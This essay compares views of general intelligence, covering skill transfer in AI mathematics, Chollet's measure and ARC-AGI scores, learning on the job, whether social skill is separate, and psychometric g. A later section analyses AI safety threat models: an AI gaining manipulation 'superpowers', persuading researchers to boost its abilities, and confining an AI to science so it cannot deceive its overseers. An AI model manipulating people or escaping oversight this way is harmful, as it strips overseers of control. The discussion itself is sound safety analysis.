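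Some of the results also support the premise that different problems share structure, at least within mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find his favourite trick, which replaces one geometric object with another from a different field, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. In May, an OpenAI model had applied algebraic number theory to geometry to disprove a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. According to 南's Chinese news report *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (2026), OpenAI's researchers thought these two fields were about as close as marathon running and pole vaulting. But the mathematician Thomas Bloom attributed the success to the model pursuing approaches that people would have given up on, so patience may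 have mattered as much as breadth.

Ngo was partly right. He correctly predicted that superhuman theorem-proving would arrive while people still did most other jobs. He was also right to doubt that AI would need to think in a sharply different way before it could solve open scientific problems, although the models of 2026 are not simply larger versions of GPT-3, because they had a lot of reinforcement learning that it lacked. But he was extrapolating from systems that could do only one thing, and the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis can do a great many. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, AI will be superhuman at mathematics but far from AGI for only a very short time.

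Neither view helps much in predicting when any of this will happen. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035.

The proof also cannot show whether practicing mathematics made Claude better at other work, as this view requires. Claude might be good at mathematics because it is broadly capable, or Anthropic might find it convenient to train one model for everything.

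*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to the proof, which was that the methods should generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. His claim is about the methods, which can generalise even if the ability they produce does not. Anthropic could use the same training process in chemistry, for example, but it would still need chemical problems with quick and reliable tests, much as the coverage view expects. If the ability itself generalises, practice in mathematics should already have made Claude better at chemistry, and at work that nobody can easily test.

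## The view that general intelligence is the ability to learn

People who equate general intelligence with the ability to learn see a system's existing skills, however many it has, as products of past training. They think its generality lies in how little it needs to acquire the next skill. For example, a model that is good at this year's tax rules got that way by training on them. If parliament rewrites the rules, they would judge the model's generality by how quickly it can learn the new ones. They would therefore care less about whether practising proofs makes a model better at chemistry than about whether it helps the model learn chemistry faster.

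### Chollet's measure

The AI researcher François Chollet gave this view its most exact form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He pointed out that developers who know in advance what a test contains can get almost any score they like. They can write the knowledge into the system, as IBM's engineers did with chess, or give it unlimited practice. Neither method tells us how the system would cope with a different task. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. For a single task, his measure is roughly:

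skill × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

He then weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

Skill is the average score on new examples of the task once learning has stopped. The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the fraction that the system has at the start. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing French doesn't count against a system that is learning chess. Experience is the sum of the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of training. If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten lessons, ninety repeats add nothing to its experience, but all hundred lessons count for a slow learner that still needs the repeats.

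The difficulty of generalisation is the fraction of the program that is still missing given the system's initial knowledge and the simplest perfect solution to the training examples. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. Suppose −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right. If the simplest rule worked for every new point, the difficulty would be zero.

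Suppose two systems learn the same board game and both end up winning 90% of their test games. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 200 of those bits, so their prior knowledge is 0.2. Assume the difficulty of generalisation is 0.5 for both. Each practice game contains 30 bits of relevant information. The first system needs 10 games, so its experience is 300 bits, or 0.3. The second learns so little from each game that it needs 100, so its experience is 3. The first system's intelligence at this task is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 3.2 = 0.14. By Chollet's measure, the first is over six times as intelligent, even though their win rates are the same. The real gap would probably be larger, because after 100 games less of the test would be new to the second system, which lowers the difficulty. A third system programmed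 with all 1,000 bits would score zero, since it would have nothing left to generalise.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure for a real system, because no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a task. Chollet presented his definition as a useful guide for research and accepted that others could be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Most people would consider an elderly judge intelligent if she decided cases wisely, even if she learned slowly, but Chollet's measure leaves out most of that intelligence.

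### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to put the idea into practice. The puzzles require only knowledge that he thinks people are born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They use no language, and each has its own rule. In the first two versions, the solver is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

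ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, and has to discover what the moves do and how to win. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the score depends on how many moves the player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more moves than the human baseline.

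Models have improved rapidly on both of the newer tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score for a leading model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in another. It took fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% in the second set-up, while Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard one with 81.2%.

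In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits Astra's higher score to the software around the model, but that software only preserves the model's own work. OpenAI had already tried something similar in July with an older model, GPT-5.6, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Tripling that model's best official score of 13% gives only about 40%, so better memory cannot account for all of Astra's result.

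These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat skills from training. A model can learn new rules from what it has just seen in its prompt while its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that learns this way and keeps its notes in files. It tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the game, then writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

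However, ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a system makes during the game. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar games beforehand, Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience or prior knowledge, but ARC-AGI-3 would not lower the model's score for it. A high score therefore shows that a system learns new games quickly, but not how much training it needed to do so.

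Some people are trying to reduce that training. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of the public puzzles in the first version of the test, more than many language models, but only 7% in the second. The model can't do anything else, but given how little experience it had, it may be a better learner than some systems with higher scores.

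ARC Prize plans to launch a fourth version of its tests in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The foundation has always described the tests as a way to find what still separates AI from AGI, so a new version fits their stated purpose. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a simpler illustration in November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said AI models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every competition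 problem they can find and then generate more.

Sutskever was trying to explain why models did so well on tests but had so little effect on the economy. He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. One possible cause was how companies choose training environments. Pretraining requires little choice because companies use all the text they can get, but they do have to choose what to train on in reinforcement learning. Sutskever suspected that researchers took ideas from the benchmarks they wanted their next model to do well on. If models also generalise "dramatically worse than people", as he believed, this would raise test scores without helping much elsewhere.

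Models have become much better since then, but they still do better on tests than at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

One reply to Sutskever is that the second student didn't learn to program in 100 hours from nothing. Patel suggested that a person's childhood, or the billions of years of evolution before it, might be equivalent to a model's pretraining. Sutskever answered that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply. He took evolution more seriously, because our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, which may help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten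 hours. But they did not write programs or do algebra, so he concluded that people must have a better way of learning.

That conclusion may be premature. Programming is new, but it could still draw on older abilities, as Yudkowsky argued about mathematics. The example also compares two different people. The second student probably has a better career because of whatever made 100 hours of practice enough, which Sutskever called the "it" factor. This doesn't show that another 9,900 hours would have harmed that student. The example is therefore good evidence that fast learning is a sign of broad ability, but weaker evidence that heavy practice makes a learner narrow.

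### Whether slow learning matters

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from the same month, estimates the difference in learning speed. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The post compares this with an imaginary professional who plays for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. Even that person would have only 23 years of playing time, so people learn the game over 2,500 times faster.

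But DeepMind only had to train AlphaStar once, and as Drexler points out, training can be spread over many copies. If DeepMind had made a million copies, the 60,000 years would have come to about 22 days per copy, far less than any human professional needs.

Copying works less well when there is little to practise on. The post mentions psychotherapy, where privacy makes recordings rare, and private negotiations. Copying also works badly when the task keeps changing. Some leading StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. A million copies would all have had the same weaknesses, and none would have learned from its defeats.

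The post was much too pessimistic about what slow learners can achieve. It put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand, partly because it held that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field. A year later, language models had proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled dozens of other open problems. A model can evidently make discoveries even if it needed far more mathematics in training than any person could read.

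### Learning on the job

People learn most of a job by doing it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that AI companies' training environments made little sense if AGI was close. He reasoned that nobody needed to build in skills such as using Excel if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't. He had earlier blamed models' inability to learn on the job for the slow spread of AI in large companies. In a thread quoted in Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he wrote that the obstacle was the difficulty of getting humanlike work out of language models, not managers who were too stodgy to use them.

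Patel's argument leaves out the possibility that training on many skills could produce a good learner. His later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes this as AI companies' bet. They hope that training a model on millions of checkable tasks will teach it general habits, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended project despite mistakes and confusion. Optimists expect more training to overcome slow learning too, as it overcame many problems in language processing once thought fundamental. The ARC-AGI-3 results give them some support, since models trained in the current way can now learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people.

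But a job takes much more learning than a game. A player can write a game's rules in a file, whereas a new employee gradually learns which clients need careful handling, whose advice to trust and what the company means by "urgent". Patel guessed that new researchers at SSI become useful within about six months. Notes can hold some of what they learn in that time, but a model has to find and reread the right notes whenever it needs them. It is unclear whether better notes will be enough or whether models will have to keep changing their weights as they work.

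Sutskever favours a system that continues to learn after its release. He compared a future superintelligence to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows very little but can become a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. This would produce one model with the skills for every job, which is also the goal of the coverage view, without anyone having to build an environment for each skill.

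### Whether people are general

Sutskever also said that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning instead. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues, goes further and argues that even our ability to learn is specialised. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it's now fairly easy to write a program that beats him. The paper argues that people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to learn.

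Chollet had made a similar point by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. People evolved to run on the savanna and can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they couldn't survive on Venus. Our minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest algorithms. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and fail in four.

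Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. The two sides agree on most of the facts here and differ mainly over whether "general" should describe what a brain could do in principle or what it can do in a lifetime.

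Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose speed of adaptation as the goal, including how fast a system learns important tasks that people can't do. They expect specialised systems to beat general ones. They also think progress would be easier to measure, because researchers can time how long a system takes to learn something new, whereas a test of all valuable work would have to keep growing.

Their chess example doesn't fit this goal very well. Carlsen loses to computers because they perform better, but he may have needed far fewer games than they did to reach grandmaster level. Chollet advised choosing a level of skill that both learners can reach and comparing how much experience each needs to get there. Speed of adaptation also depends on which tasks researchers choose to time. For example, a system might learn any new board game in minutes but take years to learn how to handle a new boss.

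## The view that social and political skill stands apart

Some people expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics and programming while remaining mediocre at handling a new boss, holding a coalition together or getting a budget approved. They think social and political skill is largely independent of other abilities.

### Two meanings of "self-contained"

The view that social and political skill stands apart can mean that being good at mathematics or code does not make a person or system socially skilled, or that a person or system can be socially skilled without much general ability. People often treat these as one claim, but either can be true without the other.

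A mediator who settles a dispute between farmers over a river has to understand water law and crop prices, remember what each family told her last month, and guess how they will react to an offer. She also needs years of practice with angry people. If she is typical, training in mathematics will not produce social skill, but strong social skill requires considerable general ability.

A salesman who can charm almost anyone but can't follow a contract has social skill without much general ability. A former engineer who joins his firm might work out by careful reasoning what the salesman does by feel. In that case, technical training would have helped the engineer with social skill, even though the salesman never needed that training.

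If technical training doesn't produce social skill, AI companies can't reach general intelligence by training on mathematics and code alone. And if social skill needs little general ability, a system could become dangerously good at manipulating people, or good at a job such as receptionist, well before it was good at much else. The usual argument that social skill is separate has four premises, which mostly concern what technical training can achieve.

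### Clever people and successful people

The argument starts from the observation that social skill is only loosely tied to general intelligence in people. Many who make it accept that IQ tests measure something real and lasting, but deny that the tests capture social, emotional or therapeutic skills. They expect machines to first take over jobs that depend on raw intellectual processing. They also point out that people pay human teachers for lessons they could get from free videos, and pay three times as much for a drink in a bar as it would cost at home. But the bar example only shows that customers like human company, since they could avoid a machine as charming as any barman just because it is a machine.

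In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman cite the army entrance test scores of Swedish men in prominent jobs. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, who are about three standard deviations above average.

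In the same data, however, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, so intelligence seems to help people get these jobs. Holding a job is also a poor measure of social skill. Medical schools select students by exam, while voters may care more about a candidate's party.

Patel has made the related point that the most powerful people in the world are not the smartest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum essay from 2026, responds that powerful people make up for this by hiring physicists, and that AI systems will be able to hire people and other AIs. This is true, but it does not explain why physicists work for politicians rather than the reverse.

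A skill can also be slow to learn without being independent of intelligence. *There are only four skills* (Habryka, 2026) describes a small organisation whose staff switch between programming, legal work and repairing a hotel. Habryka found that clever people can become expert at a new task within six months if they are already good at a similar one. But managing people, which includes organisational politics, took them a year or more to learn, whatever else they were good at. He still thinks general intelligence matters more than anything else for every kind of task, and that measures of emotional intelligence add very little to it. He guesses that management takes so long to learn because the feedback is terrible. These are one manager's impressions of unusually able staff, but they show how social skill could need its own practice and still come more easily to people with high general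 ability.

Even if social skill is only weakly linked to intelligence in people, the link might be much stronger in machines. Everyone has a brain that evolved for living in groups and has practised dealing with other people since birth, so people may differ in social skill mostly for reasons other than intelligence. A machine without that background might have to rely on general reasoning to understand people.

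### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Social skill also depends on knowing particular people and institutions. A new finance director, for example, has to learn that the chairman hates surprises and that two departments have barely spoken since a failed merger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so a model can't learn it by reading. They expected that AI developers would have to learn from experience in each sector separately, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks, and that privacy would limit how much organisations shared. Barak and Edelman add that leaders who succeed in one place often fail in another that seems similar, citing Steve Jobs at Apple and at NeXT.

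But a human newcomer doesn't know about the chairman either, and companies hire outsiders because they expect them to learn such things. The premise therefore shows that social skill requires learning on the job, which Sutskever already wants AI systems to do. A system that could do this might learn an organisation's politics in the same way as its accounts. It might do so faster than a person if it could read every email and attend every meeting, provided that staff still spoke frankly in front of it. Unwritten knowledge is also common in laboratories and old software projects, so it doesn't separate social work from technical work.

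### Slow results

AI models improve fastest at tasks they can attempt many times for a quick and reliable score, and political plans are poorly suited to this. Barak and Edelman explain the difficulty in terms of dead ends, or mistakes that ruin a plan. If each step carries a 10% chance of such a mistake, the chance of completing *H* steps is 0.9^*H*, which is 35% for ten steps but only about 0.5% for fifty. A model practising the fifty-step plan would succeed roughly once in 200 attempts and learn very little from the rest. Games such as chess are long too, but a system like AlphaZero can return to an earlier position and try a different move, whereas a minister can't go back to before they insulted a coalition partner.

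Simulations help only if they resemble the real thing. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades to improve through a similar cycle because mistakes on the road are so harmful. Experiments on people and organisations also cause social harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will, or should, let AI developers expand them quickly.

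Many social tasks give quicker feedback than this, though. A fundraiser knows within minutes whether someone has donated, and a developer could score thousands of such conversations. Language models could also play the other side in practice negotiations, although a model trained this way would learn what works on language models rather than on people. And some technical work is as slow as politics. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay gave the example of Hamilton's plan for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. It wasn't obvious that the plan would be useful until Perelman turned it into a proof. Still, mathematicians can check each step of a proof as they go, while a party leader can't check a ten-year plan to win back rural voters in the same way.

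A skill whose results take a long time to appear is hard to train directly, but it isn't necessarily separate from other skills. If developers can't give a model enough practice at politics, it will have to learn political skill from reading or from practice at other things. How much it learns that way depends on how well skills transfer, which is the question in dispute.

### Diminishing returns

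The last premise is that extra ability soon stops helping, because the outcome depends on other people's choices, trust, position and luck. Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting. Sophisticated forecasts are much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but the advantage shrinks as they look further ahead, until neither does better than a basic rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, which involve many people who are hard to predict.

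Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The human can ask an AI adviser what to do and why, and might be told to sell a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive would have a large advantage only if it could find strategies too complicated to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons that depend on a huge number of possible replies. The board would have to follow such a strategy for years before finding out whether it worked. Barak and Edelman doubt that the real world is predictable enough for this kind of planning, or that a sensible board would trust it. They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

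They are sceptical about manipulation for a simpler reason: superior intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy. But a dog owner who offers a piece of sausage usually gets the bone. Persuasion depends partly on finding out what the other side wants, and intelligence helps with that. Adults also understand arguments, promises and threats, so a clever persuader has more ways to influence them than an owner has to influence a dog.

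Luck also matters less over many attempts. Suppose an AI negotiator beats its opponent 55% of the time. Nobody would notice this advantage in a single negotiation, but over 100 independent negotiations, the AI would have an 82% chance of winning more than half. The weather comparison applies best to one large decision with distant consequences, such as a merger, and much less to a million short conversations with voters.

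Narayanan and Kapoor used the idea of diminishing returns to predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think many human activities have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that no amount of ability can prevent, and that people are already close to this limit.

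*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that these predictions are already false or soon will be, and that people working on a problem can't tell whether they have reached the limit of what is possible or only their own limit. People had got stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The example is a good warning, but people, unlike proteins, become suspicious when someone tries to predict them, and a reputation for clever persuasion can make the next person harder to persuade.

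The evidence so far does not settle the prediction about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or betray their employer is different. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that professional persuaders are near the limit of persuasion in general.

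### Bostrom's reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats social skill as another ability that a superintelligent system could acquire. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have, along with hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. He does not assume that a system would have all of them at once. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives the example of an AI that is very good at AI research and uses that skill to build the social skills it lacks. Bostrom describes other intellectual abilities as being within such a system's "indirect reach".

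Bostrom could therefore agree that practice at programming does not make a model persuasive, but he would add that a model skilled enough at programming could make itself persuasive or build another model that was. This repeats the argument from automated AI research and has the same weakness, because the system still has to find out how people react. It could catch up quickly if it only lacks a good way to learn from the billions of conversations already written down, but it would take longer if it had to earn people's trust over several years.

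*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* suggests that human abilities draw on many skills, some of which support each other while others are unrelated or interfere with each other. For example, a habit of correcting every error is useful when writing a proof but can make socializing harder. A system that gained social skill might have to learn when not to use some of its other abilities.

Social skill could also lead to general ability. A contributor to the reading group discussion *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers* pointed out that an AI with superhuman powers of manipulation could get human researchers to improve its other abilities. That could only happen if a system can be extremely persuasive without being very capable in other ways. This scenario is the most worrying consequence of the idea that social skill needs little general ability.

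### The social origin of intelligence

One evolutionary theory suggests that social skill requires a great deal of intelligence. In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) observed that apes solve difficult reasoning problems in laboratories, but he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning to solve a practical problem. Chimpanzees catch termites with sticks, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying older animals. The gorillas he watched for two months had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play.

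Humphrey concluded that apes need their intelligence to deal with each other. He thought life on Robinson Crusoe's island became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived and Crusoe had another person to deal with. Each ape benefits from keeping the group together and also from getting the better of others in it. It has to predict how they will respond to what it does, using evidence that is ambiguous and keeps changing, partly because of its own actions. Humphrey compared this to chess, in which players have to think through possible moves and the replies to them.

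He also described how this could have made our ancestors steadily cleverer. An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so any inherited trait that helps it outwit them soon spreads. The next generation then faces cleverer rivals and needs more intelligence to do equally well. A chimpanzee that finds a better way of catching termites would not set off this process, because the termites don't gain the same skill.

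If Humphrey is right, social skill "goes hand in hand with intellect", and a system with little general ability could not have much social skill. He argues that abilities that evolved for social life spread to other things. In a summary quoted in the blog post *Nicholas Humphrey* (2010), he says that people's social habits of thought even affect how they treat lifeless objects. But his theory does not imply that training in mathematics brings social skill.

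The theory may also be wrong, or only partly right. Humphrey was guessing that most practical problems can be solved without much creative thought, and he based this guess largely on how apes and hunter-gatherers seem to live. Some of the demands of social life could also have led to the evolution of specialised abilities, such as recognising faces, that don't help with anything else.

### An AI that knows only science

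Some AI safety researchers hope that scientific and social skill can be kept apart, because an AI that knew nothing about people would find it harder to deceive them. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) argues for this with the example of an AI that designs a city's transport system. People inspect its plans before building anything. An AI that has learned what people tend to approve of may produce a plan that looks good but works badly. If the AI knows only about transport, a plan that looks good to people is more likely to be good. The paper compares this to an exam, which is a better test of students who have studied the subject than of students who have studied past papers.

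Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that knowledge of people would make programming mistakes more dangerous. If someone accidentally reversed the sign of an AI's goal, a system designed to solve abstract puzzles would do badly at them, but one designed to satisfy human preferences might work towards whatever people wanted least.

Evan Hubinger described a version called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which partly reveal a model's internal processing, to check that it dealt only with those subjects. The proposal depends on technical training not also producing social skill. Whether a system could have social skill alone doesn't affect it.

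It may be impossible to keep information about people out of the problems. A transport system has passengers, and Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even a set of puzzles contains clues about whoever designed it. Developers would also have to turn vague wishes into exact tasks themselves, since the AI would not understand what they meant. Hubinger adds that a model confined to science might build another model without that limit.

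Such an AI would also be less useful, although Hubinger thought that work on problems such as protein folding could be worth more than any other use of AI. More seriously, it could not help make later systems safe, because that requires thinking about people and what they want. It might produce technology that made advanced AI much easier to build without making it easier to control.

Developers have since trained models on human text rather than in artificial worlds. Kumar and Garrabrant expected that a model trained on human text and video would be much more likely to learn about people than one trained in an artificial world. The language models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 were first trained on human text, so their training included material about flattery, bargaining and workplace conflict before they were trained to write proofs.

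## What correlations between human abilities show

The four views make different assumptions about how abilities are related, a question psychologists have studied in people for over a century. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but people who practise one task rarely get better at very different ones. These findings are compatible because comparing different people reveals little about what happens when one person learns.

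### The positive manifold

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in different subjects. Pupils who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, with a correlation of 0.83 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Classics and mathematics correlated at 0.70. Even the ability to tell musical notes apart correlated with mathematics at 0.45. All fifteen correlations between his six measures were positive.

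Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in almost every set of mental tests. The correlations vary a lot in size. When a group of Scots took a standard adult intelligence test with eleven parts, vocabulary and general knowledge correlated at 0.72, but repeating strings of digits and assembling jigsaw-like puzzles correlated at only 0.14.

Spearman thought that each result combined a general ability, which he called g, with an ability specific to that subject. Larger studies soon contradicted this simple version, because similar tests correlated more strongly than g alone could explain. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate abilities instead, but he later accepted that these correlated too. Psychologists eventually combined both ideas in a hierarchy. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalysed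 more than 460 sets of test results and arranged abilities on three levels, with many narrow ones at the bottom, about eight broad ones such as memory and reasoning above them, and g at the top. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use to define AGI come from a later version of this hierarchy.

The general factor (g) typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. It also helps predict people's school results, job performance, income and health. So g is a useful summary of how people differ, but researchers disagree about whether it is more than a summary.

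### How one factor can produce many correlations

In the simplest model, a person's score on each test is

score = loading × g + specific part

where the loading is a number that expresses how closely the test is tied to g, and the specific part has nothing to do with g or with any other test. All the scores are on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. Since two tests have only g in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

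Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on g, arithmetic 0.7 and puzzles 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Squaring each loading gives the share of that test's variance that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for puzzles. The average is about 50%, similar to the average for real tests.

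Researchers have to work in the other direction, because they can see the correlations but not g. With three tests, this is easy. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of that is vocabulary's loading, 0.8. But a similar calculation will produce loadings for almost any three positive correlations, so it can't show that the model is right. For that they need a fourth test. If memory has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with the other tests at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations within the pairs should give the same answer each time:

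0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168

Spearman tested for a general factor by checking whether this equality held. It often doesn't hold for real scores, which is one reason later psychologists added broad abilities below g.

Any set of tests that all correlate positively will yield a general factor. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance, although no underlying ability had produced the correlations. When he allowed only correlations between 0 and 0.5, the figure was still 29%. The large share of variance that g accounts for is therefore weak evidence that g is a real thing in the brain. But the positive correlations between real tests, such as the one Spearman found between doing well in classics and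 telling musical notes apart, still need explaining, because they aren't mathematically necessary.

### Four explanations

The most obvious explanation is a common cause. Some property of the brain, such as its speed or the capacity of its working memory, might affect performance on every test. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare g in this sense to temperature. Thermometer readings rise and fall together because temperature causes all of them. But they point out that g could also be like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing any of them to do well. They add that a century of research has produced no agreement on what the common cause would be.

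#### Sampling

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that abilities can correlate without a common cause. He supposed that the mind has very many small, independent elements, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

For example, suppose the mind has 1,000 elements that vary independently, so people who are strong in one are no more likely to be strong in another. Each of two tests draws on 400 elements chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those elements. If each element has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 400. On average, the tests share 40% of their elements, or 160, so the covariance of the scores is 160 and their correlation is 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4. Many real tests correlate about this much, but this imaginary mind has no general ability.

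Thomson's model can also reproduce the earlier example exactly. If vocabulary draws on 640 elements, arithmetic on 490 and puzzles on 360, their expected correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A derivation in *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2009) shows that random sampling produces the same pattern as a single factor, whatever the size of the samples. The scores also pass Spearman's four-test check. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) likewise found that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different things about how the brain works.

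Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson only divided general ability into parts. Tredoux argues that because every element can contribute to any test, the elements together are what people mean by a general ability, and that the share of elements a test draws on is the same thing as its loading on the general factor. He adds that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so something must divide up the work and combine the results, and Thomson never explained what that is.

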